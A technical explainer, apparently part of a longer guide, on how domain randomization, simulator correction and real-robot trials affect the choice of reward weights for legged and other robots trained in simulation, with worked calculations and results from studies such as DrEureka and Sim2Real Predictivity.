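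When an exploit is only suspected, there is no known behavior to penalize or limit. For example, a robot may fall on hardware even though every rerun looks normal. Fitting the simulator's motor model is a sensible first step because it needs only seconds of data and removes a frequent cause of failure, whether or not the policy was exploiting it. Adding a general energy penalty takes even less effort, but it can calm the gait without correcting the simulator's error.

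This rule is inferred from how the repairs work rather than from a direct comparison of all three. *ECO* compares a limit with a penalty, and Bjelonic and colleagues compare simulators using one reward, but neither study tests all three repairs on the same exploit.

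## How does domain randomization change which weights work?

Even a carefully fitted simulator leaves some parameters uncertain, because floors differ in friction, batteries run down and robots carry loads. Domain randomization therefore trains one policy across many simulators, with physical parameters drawn at random from ranges the engineer chooses. A gait then has to score well in all of them, so the same reward weights can produce a different gait, and some exploits no longer increase the reward.

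### The average over sampled physics

Training maximizes the average return over sampled simulators, the same J(π) = E_ξ[ J(π, ξ) ] that appeared in the analysis of selection bias. Most setups draw the physical parameters ξ uniformly from the ranges, according to *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020). Because the reward is a weighted sum, the weights can move outside the average:

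J(π) = Σ wᵢ E_ξ[ Rᵢ(π, ξ) ]

where Rᵢ is the discounted total of reward term i over a run. Randomization changes the averages that the weights multiply, and leaves the weights alone.

Suppose an exploit adds 1 to the return where the friction suits it and costs 3 elsewhere. If it works in a fraction p of the samples, the average change is

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

so it pays only if it works in more than 75 percent of them. Say it needs a friction coefficient of at least 0.6. If training draws the coefficient from 0.5 to 1.25, the exploit works in 87 percent of samples and pays. If the engineer extends the range down to 0.2, it works in only 62 percent, and training should drop it.

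Changing the reward weights can undo this. The exploit increases expected reward when p exceeds loss / (gain + loss). If the gain comes from the speed term and the loss from a collision penalty, doubling the speed weight raises the gain to 2 and lowers the threshold to 60 percent, so the exploit increases expected reward again even with the wider range. If the loss is instead the speed reward a robot misses after falling, doubling the weight doubles both the gain and the loss, and the threshold stays at 75 percent.

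This calculation assumes that the policy behaves the same way in every sample. A policy with a memory of recent sensor readings could test the floor and use the exploit only where the grip allows it. This would increase the expected reward at almost any p if testing sacrifices little reward. It is also less dangerous, because the policy should walk normally on a real slippery floor if the robot's readings there resemble the simulated ones.

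He and Xu's survey *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes methods that average only the worst samples. If training counted only the worst fifth, and the samples were otherwise equal, the same exploit would have to work in more than 95 percent of the samples. He and Xu say the resulting caution helps when the target is unknown and failure is expensive, but otherwise wastes performance.

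Domain randomization doesn't remove an exploit that works in every sample. The policy still gets the full gain from it, however wide the ranges are. For example, if the simulated ground is always rigid, a policy could push off with short, hard taps that a soft floor would absorb. Varying friction, mass and motor strength might make the taps more or less effective, but no sample would contain a floor that absorbs them. The engineer would have to vary the floor's softness, which Cha and colleagues say simulators often don't allow during training.

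An error shared by every sample doesn't necessarily cause an exploit. Ma and colleagues simulated a rigid yoga ball in every sample, yet their policy balanced on a real, soft one. In one example configuration, the language model varied the ball's bounciness and friction widely to make up for the missing deformation.

### Forceful or cautious under the same weights

Widening a range can make a gait more forceful or more cautious, depending on the parameter. Take an invented robot with two possible gaits. The forceful one uses 10 units of squared torque per step and the cautious one uses 4. Their tracking rewards per step are:

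| Condition | Forceful gait | Cautious gait |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Slippery floor | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Heavy load | 0.90 | 0.40 |

With a torque weight w, the forceful gait wins if its average tracking advantage is more than 6w.

| Training samples | Average advantage of the forceful gait | It wins if w is below |
|---|---|---|
| All normal | 0.15 | 0.025 |
| A quarter slippery, the rest normal | 0.025 | 0.004 |
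| A quarter with a heavy load, the rest normal | 0.24 | 0.04 |

At a torque weight of 0.01, adding slippery floors turns a forceful gait into a cautious one. At 0.03, adding heavy loads does the opposite. To get the forceful gait back on slippery floors, an engineer would have to cut the weight below 0.004, which could let the policy gain reward from other exploits that need a lot of torque.

Wide randomization ranges can also worsen the standing-still problem. A policy's clumsy first steps fail in more of the sampled simulations, so a penalty weight that worked without randomization may keep the robot from learning to walk.

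On the real Go1, Ma and colleagues found that policies trained on very wide randomization ranges exerted more hip torque than policies trained with the same reward on narrower ones. They attribute the extra torque to the width of the ranges, especially for friction, which went up to 10. Motor strength may also have contributed, since it varied from half to twice its normal value. A policy that commands enough torque for a half-strength motor gets twice as much as necessary from a normal one, unless it adapts to the motor's strength.

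Cha and colleagues tried three sets of randomization ranges on their humanoid TOCABI. The narrow set varied friction and mass by up to 20 percent either way, the middle set by 40 and the wide set by 60, with similar steps for delay and motor strength. The typical error in forward speed was 0.35 m/s with the narrow set, 0.20 with the middle one and 0.27 with the wide one. These figures apparently come from the MuJoCo simulator, not the robot.

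They attribute the loss from very wide ranges to conservative behavior. That can't explain why the narrow set did worst. The policies were trained in Isaac Gym, so MuJoCo's physics may have fallen outside the narrow ranges. An engineer who saw only the narrow result might raise the tracking weight, even though the ranges were the problem.

The mix of samples can change during training. *Physical AI* (2026) explains that in automatic domain randomization, each parameter's range widens once the policy meets a performance criterion within the current range. If the reward weights stay fixed, the gait they favor may change partway through training.

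### How DrEureka chooses the ranges

*DrEureka* sets the reward first and the ranges afterwards:

1. A language model writes the reward, with safety instructions, and the reward then stays fixed.
2. A first policy trains on it without randomization.
3. The program changes one physical parameter at a time, leaves the others at their defaults and runs this policy without retraining. The lowest and highest values at which the policy still meets a success criterion become the bounds for that parameter.
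4. The language model chooses which parameters to vary and picks a range for each within its bounds. It does this 16 times independently.
5. A new policy trains on each of the 16 sets of ranges.

For the Go1, some of the values were:

| Parameter | Values searched | Bounds found | One chosen range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 | 0.5 to 5 |
| Added mass, kg | −10 to 10 | −5 to 5 | −2 to 2 |
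| Motor strength, relative to normal | 0 to 2 | 0.5 to 2 | 0.75 to 1.75 |
| Speed added by a push, m/s | 0 to 10 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Change in gravity, m/s² | −10 to 10 | −1 to 1 | −0.2 to 0.2 |

The third step is similar to the rerun test for exploits, since both freeze the policy and change one setting. But if the first policy exploits high friction, it will fail at realistic values, and the bounds will exclude them. The next policy then trains only where the exploit works. Bounds that exclude a measured value are therefore a warning that the policy may rely on an exploit. This did not happen with friction on the Go1, where the policy passed even with friction set to zero, perhaps because the simulated ground kept some friction of its own.

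Changing one parameter at a time also misses failures caused by combinations. A policy may work with half-strength motors or with 5 kg of extra load, but fail with both.

Ma and colleagues couldn't rank the 16 policies in simulation because each policy's score came from a different mix of physics, so they tested all 16 on the real robot. The same problem arises when an engineer changes reward weights and randomization ranges together. The scores are comparable only if every policy runs on the same set of simulators.

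The table below gives results on the five-metre track at a target of 2 m/s. Every row uses the same reward.

| Randomization | Speed on the Go1, m/s | Distance, m |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.21 ± 0.39 | 4.17 |
| Human-designed ranges | 1.35 ± 0.16 | 4.83 |
| The full bounds | 1.43 ± 0.45 | 4.33 |
| Chosen by the model within the bounds, average of 16 | 1.66 ± 0.25 | 4.64 |
| Drawn at random within the bounds | 0.98 ± 0.45 | 2.81 |
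| Chosen by the model without bounds | 0.09 ± 0.36 | 0.31 |

The spreads of the first four rows overlap, so their order is uncertain. Random ranges did worse on average than no randomization, probably because a randomly placed range can exclude the real-world values. For example, a friction range of 6 to 9 would fit inside the bounds but match no ordinary floor.

The clearest result is in the last row, where 15 of the 16 policies moved in a jerky and dangerous way, and many immediately tripped the motors' power protection. Ma and colleagues counted these 15 as zero, so an average of 0.09 over 16 policies means the remaining one ran at about 1.4 m/s. The distances suggest it finished the track. Giving the model the full search ranges as a guide didn't help, as 15 of 16 policies still failed. Those ranges allowed changes in gravity as large as gravity itself.

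### Varying the weights and the ranges together

Fixing the reward makes the comparison fair, but the table then can't show how the best weights change with the ranges. Ma and colleagues also ran the human-written reward with the human-designed ranges, and that result gives part of the answer.

| Reward | Human-designed ranges | Ranges chosen by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 1.32 m/s | Not tested |
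| Written by the model | 1.35 m/s | 1.66 m/s |

With the human-designed ranges, the choice of reward made almost no difference to the average speed. Switching to the model's ranges while keeping the model's reward then added 0.31 m/s. The human-written reward was not tested with the model's ranges. A similar gain there would mean that the reward and the ranges contribute separately, while no gain would mean that the right ranges depend on the reward. Some dependence seems likely, since the bounds came from a policy trained on the model's reward.

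In *What Matters in Learning A Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real RL Policy...*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024) examine both choices for a small drone with four rotors. Their reward is

r = r_task + λ r_smooth

with both terms scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so λ is directly the relative weight of smoothness. Without the smoothness term, a policy may jump from full thrust to none in one step, which the simulator tolerates and a real drone can't follow. Too much smoothness prevents sharp maneuvers.

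In one study, randomizing a drone's mass and inertia, which are easy to measure, made training harder and the policy worse. Randomizing the motors' response time did not help. But small errors in the thrust coefficient, which relates rotor speed to lift, hurt flight badly, and randomizing that coefficient made the policy much more robust.

Chen and colleagues present the smoothness weight and the randomization ranges as separate factors. To see how the best smoothness weight changes with the ranges, someone would have to train policies across a grid of weights and ranges and fly each one on the same drone. Published experiments of this kind seem to be rare, if any exist.

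### Is randomization overused?

Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) argue in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited* that randomization is "neither necessary nor sufficient" in some settings. They trained trotting and pacing policies for the Laikago, a four-legged robot, without randomization, and the policies worked on the real robot. In simulation, the trotting policies could carry 9 kg of extra mass on average, and one of them carried 10 kg on the real robot. For pacing, the simulation overestimated the load, giving 20 kg compared with 8 kg on the real robot.

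Xie and colleagues found that policies did not transfer when joint control was stiff or when the policy's inputs left out the body's velocity, and that randomization alone fixed neither problem. They also found that needlessly randomizing parameters made policies conservative and added little robustness. They recommend randomizing only parameters that a sim-to-sim test has shown to matter.

Their reward may explain part of this success. It scored how closely the joints, position and orientation followed a sketched reference gait, with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. A policy that vibrated its legs or dragged a hip would depart from the sketch and lose reward immediately. Randomization may therefore be less necessary when the reward specifies the gait than when it mainly measures speed, because a speed reward leaves much more room for exploits.

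*Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) reports the opposite. On one test level, two policies trained with randomization survived 91 and 94 percent of simulated runs, and a policy trained without it survived 95 percent. On the real bicycle, policies trained without randomization vibrated strongly and fell at once. The simulated test favored the policy trained without randomization because the test had no randomization either. The researchers had also removed the sensor noise, so the vibration may have come from the policies amplifying noise rather than from errors in the simulated physics. Either way, an engineer could not have predicted the failure from the simulated survival rates.

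Tang and colleagues chose not to randomize the dynamics for assembly in *IndustReal*, and their robot still inserted most parts. They didn't test a randomized version on the real robot, so their success shows that randomization wasn't essential for that task, but not that it would have done harm.

These results are compatible if randomization is for what the engineer can't measure. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends identifying the important dynamics first, then randomizing around the remaining uncertainty. For example, Ma and colleagues' cube weighed 46 grams, and the language model varied its mass only from 40 to 50 grams, although the bounds went up to a kilogram. The 2026 book also recommends testing on both the nominal robot and parameter settings held out from training. For weight tuning, this suggests settling the ranges first,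 then scoring every candidate set of weights on the same held-out settings. If the ranges change later, the ranking may no longer hold.

### Errors that no parameter describes

In March 2026, Cha and colleagues proposed a way to cover some of the errors that ordinary randomization leaves in every sample. They start from the fact that changing a simulator's parameters has the same effect as adding torque. Suppose a joint has inertia I in the simulator, and randomization raises it by 20 percent. Its motion follows 1.2 I q̈ = τ, which can be rewritten as

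I q̈ = τ − 0.2 I q̈

The extra inertia acts like a torque that opposes acceleration. Changes in friction, mass or damping can also be written as extra torques, but the simulator's equations limit which torques are possible. For instance, a spring in the joint produces a torque of −k(q − q₀), where k is the spring's stiffness, q is the joint angle and q₀ is the rest angle, and no choice of inertia or damping can reproduce it. Cha and colleagues also mention gears whose resistance depends on their past motion, and motors whose torque varies with the rotor's position.

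The method adds torques from a small, untrained neural network that takes the robot's state as input. The simulator draws the network's parameters at random at the start of every episode, so the error is consistent within an episode but differs between episodes. The added torque can reach 50 newton-metres at a joint, and a similar force on the body can reach 80 newtons, about 8 percent of TOCABI's weight. Half of the simulated robots train without the disturbance so that the policy still learns a proper gait.

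In one test, 2,048 simulated robots walked for 20 seconds. Policies trained with ordinary randomization succeeded 94.1 percent of the time on their training ranges, and 89.5 percent when most of those ranges were 10 percent wider. Policies trained with the torque networks succeeded 99.7 and 98.4 percent of the time, even though their training included almost none of that variation. Policies trained with random torques that ignored the robot's state succeeded least often, at 82.3 and 77.9 percent.

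The hardware results are harder to explain. This method kept TOCABI walking on the gym mat where policies trained with ordinary randomization fell. But the robot's feet were also 3 kg heavier than usual and it carried extra batteries, so the softness of the mat may not have caused the falls.

The method can reduce the average reward from exploits, but it doesn't correct the simulator. If the contact solver adds energy at every landing, it still does so when the robot is disturbed, so an exploit that tolerates the added torques would survive. For example, if the exploit that gains 1 or loses 3 always works for the undisturbed half of the robots, it still increases average reward as long as it works for more than half of the disturbed ones.

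### What the theory assumes

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, prove limits on how much a randomized policy can lose in reality. They measure the loss against the best possible policy for the real robot. A central step of the proof is short:

1. Suppose there are M simulators, and some policy loses at most C in each, compared with the best policy for that simulator.
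2. The randomized policy has the highest average return, so its average loss is also at most C, and its total loss is at most MC.
3. No loss is negative. Even if the whole total falls on the simulator that matches reality, the loss there is at most MC.

The remaining task is to find a policy with a small C. For a finite set of simulators, the loss over a run of H steps has been shown to grow roughly with √H, so the loss per step roughly halves when the run is four times as long.

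The proof assumes that the real robot matches one of the simulators exactly, so a solver artifact shared by all of them violates this assumption. It also assumes that training finds the best policy on average across the simulators. That policy needs memory because it has to infer from experience which simulator it is in. Finally, the robot must be able to get from any state to any other in a limited expected time, which isn't possible if it falls and can't get up.

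When parameters vary continuously, the chance of drawing a simulator that matches reality exactly is zero. Chen and colleagues then assume that the policy's return changes smoothly near the real parameters, and their upper limit on the loss is divided by the probability of drawing a simulator close to reality. *DrEureka* gave its language model 13 parameters it could randomize for the Go1. Doubling the width of all 13 ranges would make a close draw about 8,000 times less likely and raise the limit by the same factor. The actual loss may grow much less, since it only has to stay below the limit.

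The theorem also takes the reward weights as given. It measures a policy's loss relative to the best policy under the same reward, so if the weights favor dragging a hip on the real robot, a policy that drags its hip can have almost no loss.

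## What can trials on the real robot say about the weights?

An engineer choosing reward weights in simulation needs the simulator to rank the candidates correctly, but doesn't need it to predict their exact scores. The only way to check the ranking is to run several policies on the robot, including some that did badly in simulation.

### Nine navigation policies in a scanned room

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, made this check for navigation. They trained nine policies to drive LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, to a given point. They then scanned a laboratory room with cardboard obstacles in three arrangements and ran every policy on the same routes in the scan and in the room. The 405 runs in the room took 40.5 hours, while the simulated runs took less than a minute.

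Their measure of agreement is the Pearson correlation between the simulated scores sᵢ and the real scores rᵢ:

SRCC = Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √( Σ (sᵢ − s̄)² · Σ (rᵢ − r̄)² )

The bars mark averages over the nine policies. A value of 1 means the points lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means the simulated and real scores have no linear relationship. Adding the same amount to every simulated score does not change the value.

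Kadian and colleagues first used the Habitat simulator with the settings of a public 2019 competition. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. All but one of the policies succeeded almost every time in simulation, so their simulated scores barely distinguished them, even though their real success rates varied widely.

The main cause Kadian and colleagues found was a physics artifact. A simulated robot that drove into a wall slid along it, while the real robot's bump sensors stopped it on contact. Habitat also measured each step as a straight line from start to finish, so a slide around a corner counted as a shortcut through the wall. They switched the sliding off and compared the scores again. The path score in the table is the success rate with a deduction for detours.

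| Measure | Sliding on | Sliding off |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation for success rate | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Correlation for path score | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs in the wrong order by path score, out of 36 | 9 | 5 |

This comparison is also the exploit test for nine policies, because the policies stayed fixed and only the sliding changed. In the scanned room, the three policies that had trained with sliding lost an average of 0.20 of path score when sliding was turned off. The six that had trained without it lost 0.13. Those six could not have learned to exploit sliding, so their loss shows how much easier sliding makes the task for any policy. A learned exploit would explain the extra loss in the other three, although those three had also trained with less noise in their movements.

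The improvement in the correlation from 0.18 to 0.844 is uncertain because it is based on only nine policies. The 95 percent interval is −0.55 to 0.75 for the first figure and 0.41 to 0.97 for the second. Kadian and colleagues also tried 22 combinations of sliding and motion noise and kept the one that agreed best with these same real trials. This again selects a maximum on a small sample, so the correlation would probably be lower for new policies in a new room.

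### Does the order hold for robot control?

Recent tests of this question mostly use robot arms, and the answer depends on the task. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between picking results in simulation and results from 752 real picking tasks. *X2Real* (2026) also reports 0.96 for general manipulation, but only 0.74 across all its tasks.

How well simulated scores predict real ones also depends on the simulator. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) reports that scores from Isaac Lab had a correlation of 0.65 with real scores for pushing a block and only 0.24 for routing a rope. The researchers built their own simulator and used it to follow policies through training. For one policy that packed toys, the simulated and real success rates both peaked at 5,000 training iterations and were lower at 7,000. An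 engineer can at least use a simulator that reproduces such a peak to decide when to stop training.

A high correlation can come from a single bad policy. In one comparison in *AnyRank* (2026), the correlation was high only because one policy was far from the rest, and the predictions gave no strong ranking of the others. A simple model shows why. If real scores have a standard deviation of σ_r across the candidates, and the simulator adds independent errors with a standard deviation of σ_e, the correlation is

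σ_r / √(σ_r² + σ_e²)

The correlation is 0.95 when the candidates differ by three times the simulator's error and 0.45 when they differ by half of it, even though the simulator is equally accurate in both cases. An engineer who starts with a wide range of weights and narrows it will therefore see the correlation fall.

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) recommends measures based on rank for this reason. One of them, the mean maximum rank violation, finds the most costly mistake involving each policy and averages these over all n policies:

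MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ |rᵢ − rⱼ|, counting only pairs in the wrong order

Ranking two policies in the wrong order adds nothing to the formula's result if they do equally well on the robot. For the rounded path scores that Kadian and colleagues published, the formula gives about 0.11 with sliding and 0.04 without. *DREAM* (2026) reports zero, the best possible value, on two tasks, even though success rates in simulation were mostly 7 to 14 percentage points too low. But it compared only three policies, which a random ordering would rank correctly one time in six.

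None of these arm studies compared policies that differed only in their reward weights. Such policies often perform similarly, which lowers the correlation. They have also trained in the simulator that ranks them, whereas the policy that *X2Real* tested had trained on no simulated data and so could not have learned that simulator's errors. The published correlations are therefore probably too optimistic for weight tuning.

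### Broken knees and a new penalty

Trials on hardware can also reveal damage that the reward doesn't penalize. Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 51 cm tall humanoid to play one-on-one soccer. Its fast steps and kicks worked, but the impact of its feet hitting the ground and the ball kept breaking its knee gears.

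They added a penalty on torque peaks above 5 newton-metres in the knees, summed over time. MuJoCo computes these torques from the forces that hold the joint together. The damaging loads came from outside, through the leg. An ordinary penalty on motor torque would not have covered them, because the motors in their simulator could supply at most 4.1 newton-metres.

The simulator computed the impact torques but did not model gears breaking, and no term in the reward penalized the impacts. The simulator's physics was not obviously wrong here, and rerunning it with a smaller time step would not have revealed the problem.

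The second change was a reward for keeping the body within 11.5 degrees of upright. Haarnoja and colleagues added it because the policy had learned to lean forward as it walked, which made it faster, but the real robot often fell on its face. The lean could have exploited an error in the simulated physics or just left too little margin for balance, and they don't report the rerun that would show which. With both reward terms in place, the robots rarely broke a knee gear and still scored goals.

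The robot has to be damaged before an engineer adds such a term. Haarnoja and colleagues fitted bumpers to the torso and replaced the forearms so that their robots could withstand a wide range of prototype policies.

### Letting real returns choose the randomization

Instead of reading the failures and editing the reward, an engineer can give the real scores to a search algorithm. Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019), in *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*, write the problem as

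φ* = argmax_φ J_real(π_φ), where π_φ = argmax_π E_{ξ~φ}[ J(π, ξ) ]

Here φ describes the randomization, for example the average and spread of each mass. Every candidate φ requires a full training run in simulation and then a trial on the target system.

Vuong and colleagues used the cross-entropy method, which tries a batch of settings, keeps the best few and draws the next batch around them. On two simulated walking tasks, it improved performance over the initial randomization by an average of 102 and 80 percent. But they trained in one simulator, DART, and used another, MuJoCo, in place of a real robot. The initial randomization was also crude, with a variance of 1 for every parameter, whatever its units.

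BayRn, a method by Muratore and colleagues, needs fewer trials because it uses Bayesian optimization. It fits a statistical model to all the results so far and uses it to predict the return of each untried setting, along with an uncertainty. It then tries the setting with the largest expected improvement. The researchers tested BayRn on two real devices, a motorized pendulum and an arm that swings a ball into a cup. Policies trained without randomization solved both tasks in simulation but failed on hardware. BayRn's policies had a higher median return and varied less than policies trained on fixed randomization ranges.

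BayRn needs only one number per trial, which an operator typed in for the ball-and-cup task. If the number is low, the training run may have failed or the policy may not have transferred, and the number alone isn't enough to tell which. Muratore and colleagues suggest repeating the training whenever the return in simulation is too low.

Ma and colleagues compared both kinds of search with the ranges their language model chose for the Go1. Each search used 16 real evaluations, and the reward was the same throughout. "Bounds" are the limits within which their first policy still worked.

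| How the ranges were set | Speed, m/s | Distance, m |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy method, from default values | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| Cross-entropy method, within the bounds | 1.46 ± 0.12 | 5.00 ± 0.00 |
| BayRn, within the bounds | 1.28 ± 0.62 | 4.00 ± 1.73 |
| Language model, average of 16 | 1.66 ± 0.25 | 4.64 ± 0.78 |
| Language model, best of 16 | 1.83 ± 0.07 | 5.00 ± 0.00 |

The first row started with the same variance of 1 that Vuong and colleagues used, and the robot never moved forward. BayRn's result probably depends on one bad run, because its distances are consistent with two training seeds finishing the five-metre track and one stopping after two metres. Sixteen evaluations are also very few for a search over as many as 13 physical parameters, whereas Muratore and colleagues varied four or five in their own experiments.

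The last row also needs caution, because the best set of ranges was identified only after the robot had tried all 16. If all the sets were equally good and single runs scattered by 0.25 m/s, the best of 16 three-seed averages would be expected to reach about 1.9 m/s by luck alone. The measured 1.83 m/s is therefore no evidence that one set was better than the others.

The same search would work for reward weights, with w in place of φ. But with twelve weights and 16 trials, it would be as short of data as it was here.

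### Selecting for agreement between simulation and robot

An older method uses robot trials to estimate which simulated results to trust. *The Transferability Approach* (Koos, Mouret and Doncieux, 2013) hypothesizes that the fittest controllers in simulation are often fit because of badly modelled physics. Its evolutionary algorithm scores each controller on its fitness in simulation and on the disparity between its simulated and real behavior.

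Measuring the disparity between simulation and reality requires a trial on the real robot, so the algorithm tests only a few controllers. It then fits a model that predicts the disparity of the rest from how they behave in simulation. The algorithm keeps a controller if no other controller beats it on both simulated performance and predicted disparity. On a small wheeled robot and a four-legged one, about ten real trials were enough to find controllers that performed well and transferred.

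Both scores are necessary. Suppose the springy trot from the invented example runs at 1.48 m/s in simulation and 1.10 m/s on the robot, while the old gait runs at 1.31 and 1.29 m/s. An engineer who chose by simulated speed alone would pick the trot, and one who chose by agreement alone would pick a robot that stands still, because its speed is zero in both places. The engineer would pick the old gait only if willing to give up a little simulated speed for a large gain in agreement.

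Like the performance gap, disparity also counts against a policy that does better on hardware.

Muratore and colleagues describe a later, related approach in which researchers train many policies in advance and use Bayesian optimization to pick one on the robot. An engineer could train these policies with different weight settings. Training would then not have to wait for robot trials, but the number of policies needed grows exponentially with the number of characteristics that distinguish them.

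### Correcting the simulator from robot logs

A return is a single number, while a robot records its joint angles hundreds of times in every run. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* uses these recordings to correct the simulator. Comparing two walks moment by moment works badly, because a tiny difference at the start soon puts the robots at different points in their stride. The method therefore ignores the timing. For each joint, it sorts the n simulated values and the n real ones and computes

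W = (1/n) Σ |x₍ᵢ₎ − y₍ᵢ₎|

where x₍ᵢ₎ and y₍ᵢ₎ are the i-th smallest values. If a simulated joint passes through 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 radians and the real one through 0.6, 0.2 and 0.4, the sorted values differ by 0.1 each, so W is 0.1. A comparison in the original order would give 0.23. The method does the same for joint speeds and for the policy's actions, and it needs no motion-capture cameras.

In tests between two simulators, the researchers added torque noise and timing errors and tried to recover six known joint parameters. At the highest noise level, the average error was 19 percent when they compared sorted values and 86 percent when they matched the same kind of data moment by moment.

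Researchers tied a spring to one hind leg of a real Go2, a four-legged robot. They recorded 64 four-second runs, a little over four minutes in total, and used them to fit a small neural network that adds a correcting torque at the affected joint in simulation. They then continued training the original policy in the corrected simulation. When commanded to walk forward at 1 m/s for four seconds, the robot stopped 2 metres short of its goal with the original policy and 18 centimetres short with the retrained one. The original policy also failed outright when commanded to walk sideways in one direction, while the retrained policy carried out the command.

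The reward was fine in this case, but an engineer who saw only that the robot covered half the commanded distance might have raised the weight on speed tracking.

The right correction depends on the error. When two simulators differed only in joint friction and inertia, fitting those values closed the gap, and adding a neural network did not help. When the difference involved a spring, fitting friction and inertia made the policy far worse. The corrected simulator is accurate mainly for motions like the recorded ones, so if new weights produce a very different gait, the engineer needs new recordings.

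This dependence explains why the method failed on the humanoid Digit, which had no successful backward walking to record. Adding recordings of its falls doesn't help, because a robot can fall in many ways and the recordings vary too much to match. The search can also reproduce a fall by making the simulated robot fail for an arbitrary reason, and that simulator would be a poor one for training the policy.

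Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) went further in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, replacing the simulator with a neural network during the final stage of training. Their robot, TRON 1, is a 19 kg biped with pointed feet. They wanted it to carry 15 kg and to walk on an oiled plastic sheet, both outside the range of its original training. For each task, they collected about 30 minutes of real data, fitted the network to it, and continued training the policy inside the network.

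A policy can exploit a learned simulator too. When Dai and colleagues fitted a network to data from one good policy, it predicted steady walking for another policy that in fact collapsed at once. They reduced the problem by collecting data from 20 different policies and by changing the reward to

r = r_task − |β| σ

where σ measures how much several copies of the network's output layer disagree about the next state. Disagreement is high where data are scarce, so the policy pays for going there. This β is a reward weight like any other, and it can be too low or too high. In simulated tests on a slippery floor, the success rate was 78 percent with no penalty, 94 percent at a weight of 1 and 60 percent at a weight of 10.

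On the real robot, the original policy failed in all five trials of each task, while the adapted policy succeeded in four of five with the heavy load and all five on the oil. This is reasonable evidence that the adaptation helped, but Dai and colleagues compared it with other methods only in simulation. There, simply fitting the robot's mass did almost as well with the heavy load, at 96 percent compared with 97 for the adaptation.

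A learned simulator can predict recorded data accurately and still be unfit for training. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* describes one that predicted the next step better than an established model, yet policies trained in it couldn't walk. Training takes the robot into states that aren't in the recordings.

### How much ten trials can show

Suppose that a policy from one weight setting succeeds in 9 of 10 real trials and a policy from another succeeds in 6. The lower end of the 95 percent interval for the first is the success rate p at which 9 or more successes would occur only 2.5 percent of the time:

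10 p⁹ (1 − p) + p¹⁰ = 0.025

This gives 0.555, and the same reasoning gives the other limits.

| Result | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 55% to nearly 100% |
| 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

The intervals overlap widely. Intervals can overlap even when a difference is statistically significant, but a direct test also gives little evidence of a difference here. If the two policies were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about 30 percent of the time.

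To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference between success rates of 90 and 60 percent, an engineer needs about 32 trials of each policy. For rates of 90 and 80 percent, the engineer needs about 200. In *AnyRank*, even 50 hardware trials per policy were not enough to separate two policies on a task with a coaster and a mug. Haarnoja and colleagues ran the soccer robot 50 times in simulation and 50 times in reality, and it scored 35 goals in simulation and 29 in reality. That is a drop of 12 percentage points, with an interval from a 31-point drop to a 7-point gain.

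Adding trials until the difference looks convincing makes false findings more common, because every look at the data is another chance to mistake noise for a real difference. *AnyRank* uses sequential tests, which account for repeated looks.

Measuring a quantity such as speed takes fewer trials than counting successes. If speeds vary by 0.1 m/s from run to run, about eight runs of each policy give the same 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.15 m/s.

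Those eight runs compare two policies, though, not two weight settings. Training again with the same weights and a new random seed can give a noticeably different gait. If the standard deviation of speed is 0.2 m/s between seeds and 0.1 m/s between runs of one policy, ten runs of a single policy estimate the average speed for a weight setting with a standard error of 0.20 m/s. Two runs each of five policies take the same time on the robot and cut the error to 0.09 m/s. This requires four more training runs, which use few resources compared with robot trials.

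### Tuning on one robot fits that robot

Real trials remove the simulator's errors from the score, but the weight setting that scores best was probably helped by luck. Suppose an engineer tries 20 settings, all with a true success rate of 70 percent, and gives each ten trials. On average, the best-scoring setting will succeed in about 9.4 of its ten trials. Ten new trials of that setting would bring the estimate back toward 70 percent.

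New trials on the same robot don't correct for its peculiarities. Haarnoja and colleagues found that their robots' performance declined quickly as hip joints loosened and position sensors drifted. Behavior also depended so strongly on the battery that they could run a robot for only 5 to 10 minutes per charge. Weights tuned for weeks on one such robot may suit its loose hip and therefore do worse on a new robot of the same model. This is the same bias as simulation optimization bias, except that the sample is one robot instead of a set of simulators.

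The order of the trials matters for the same reason. If an engineer tests one candidate on a full battery and the next on a half-empty one, the difference in charge may determine which performs better. Alternating the candidates within each charge avoids this without extra trials. To find out whether the chosen weights work on more than one robot, the engineer needs to test them on a second robot that wasn't used in the tuning.
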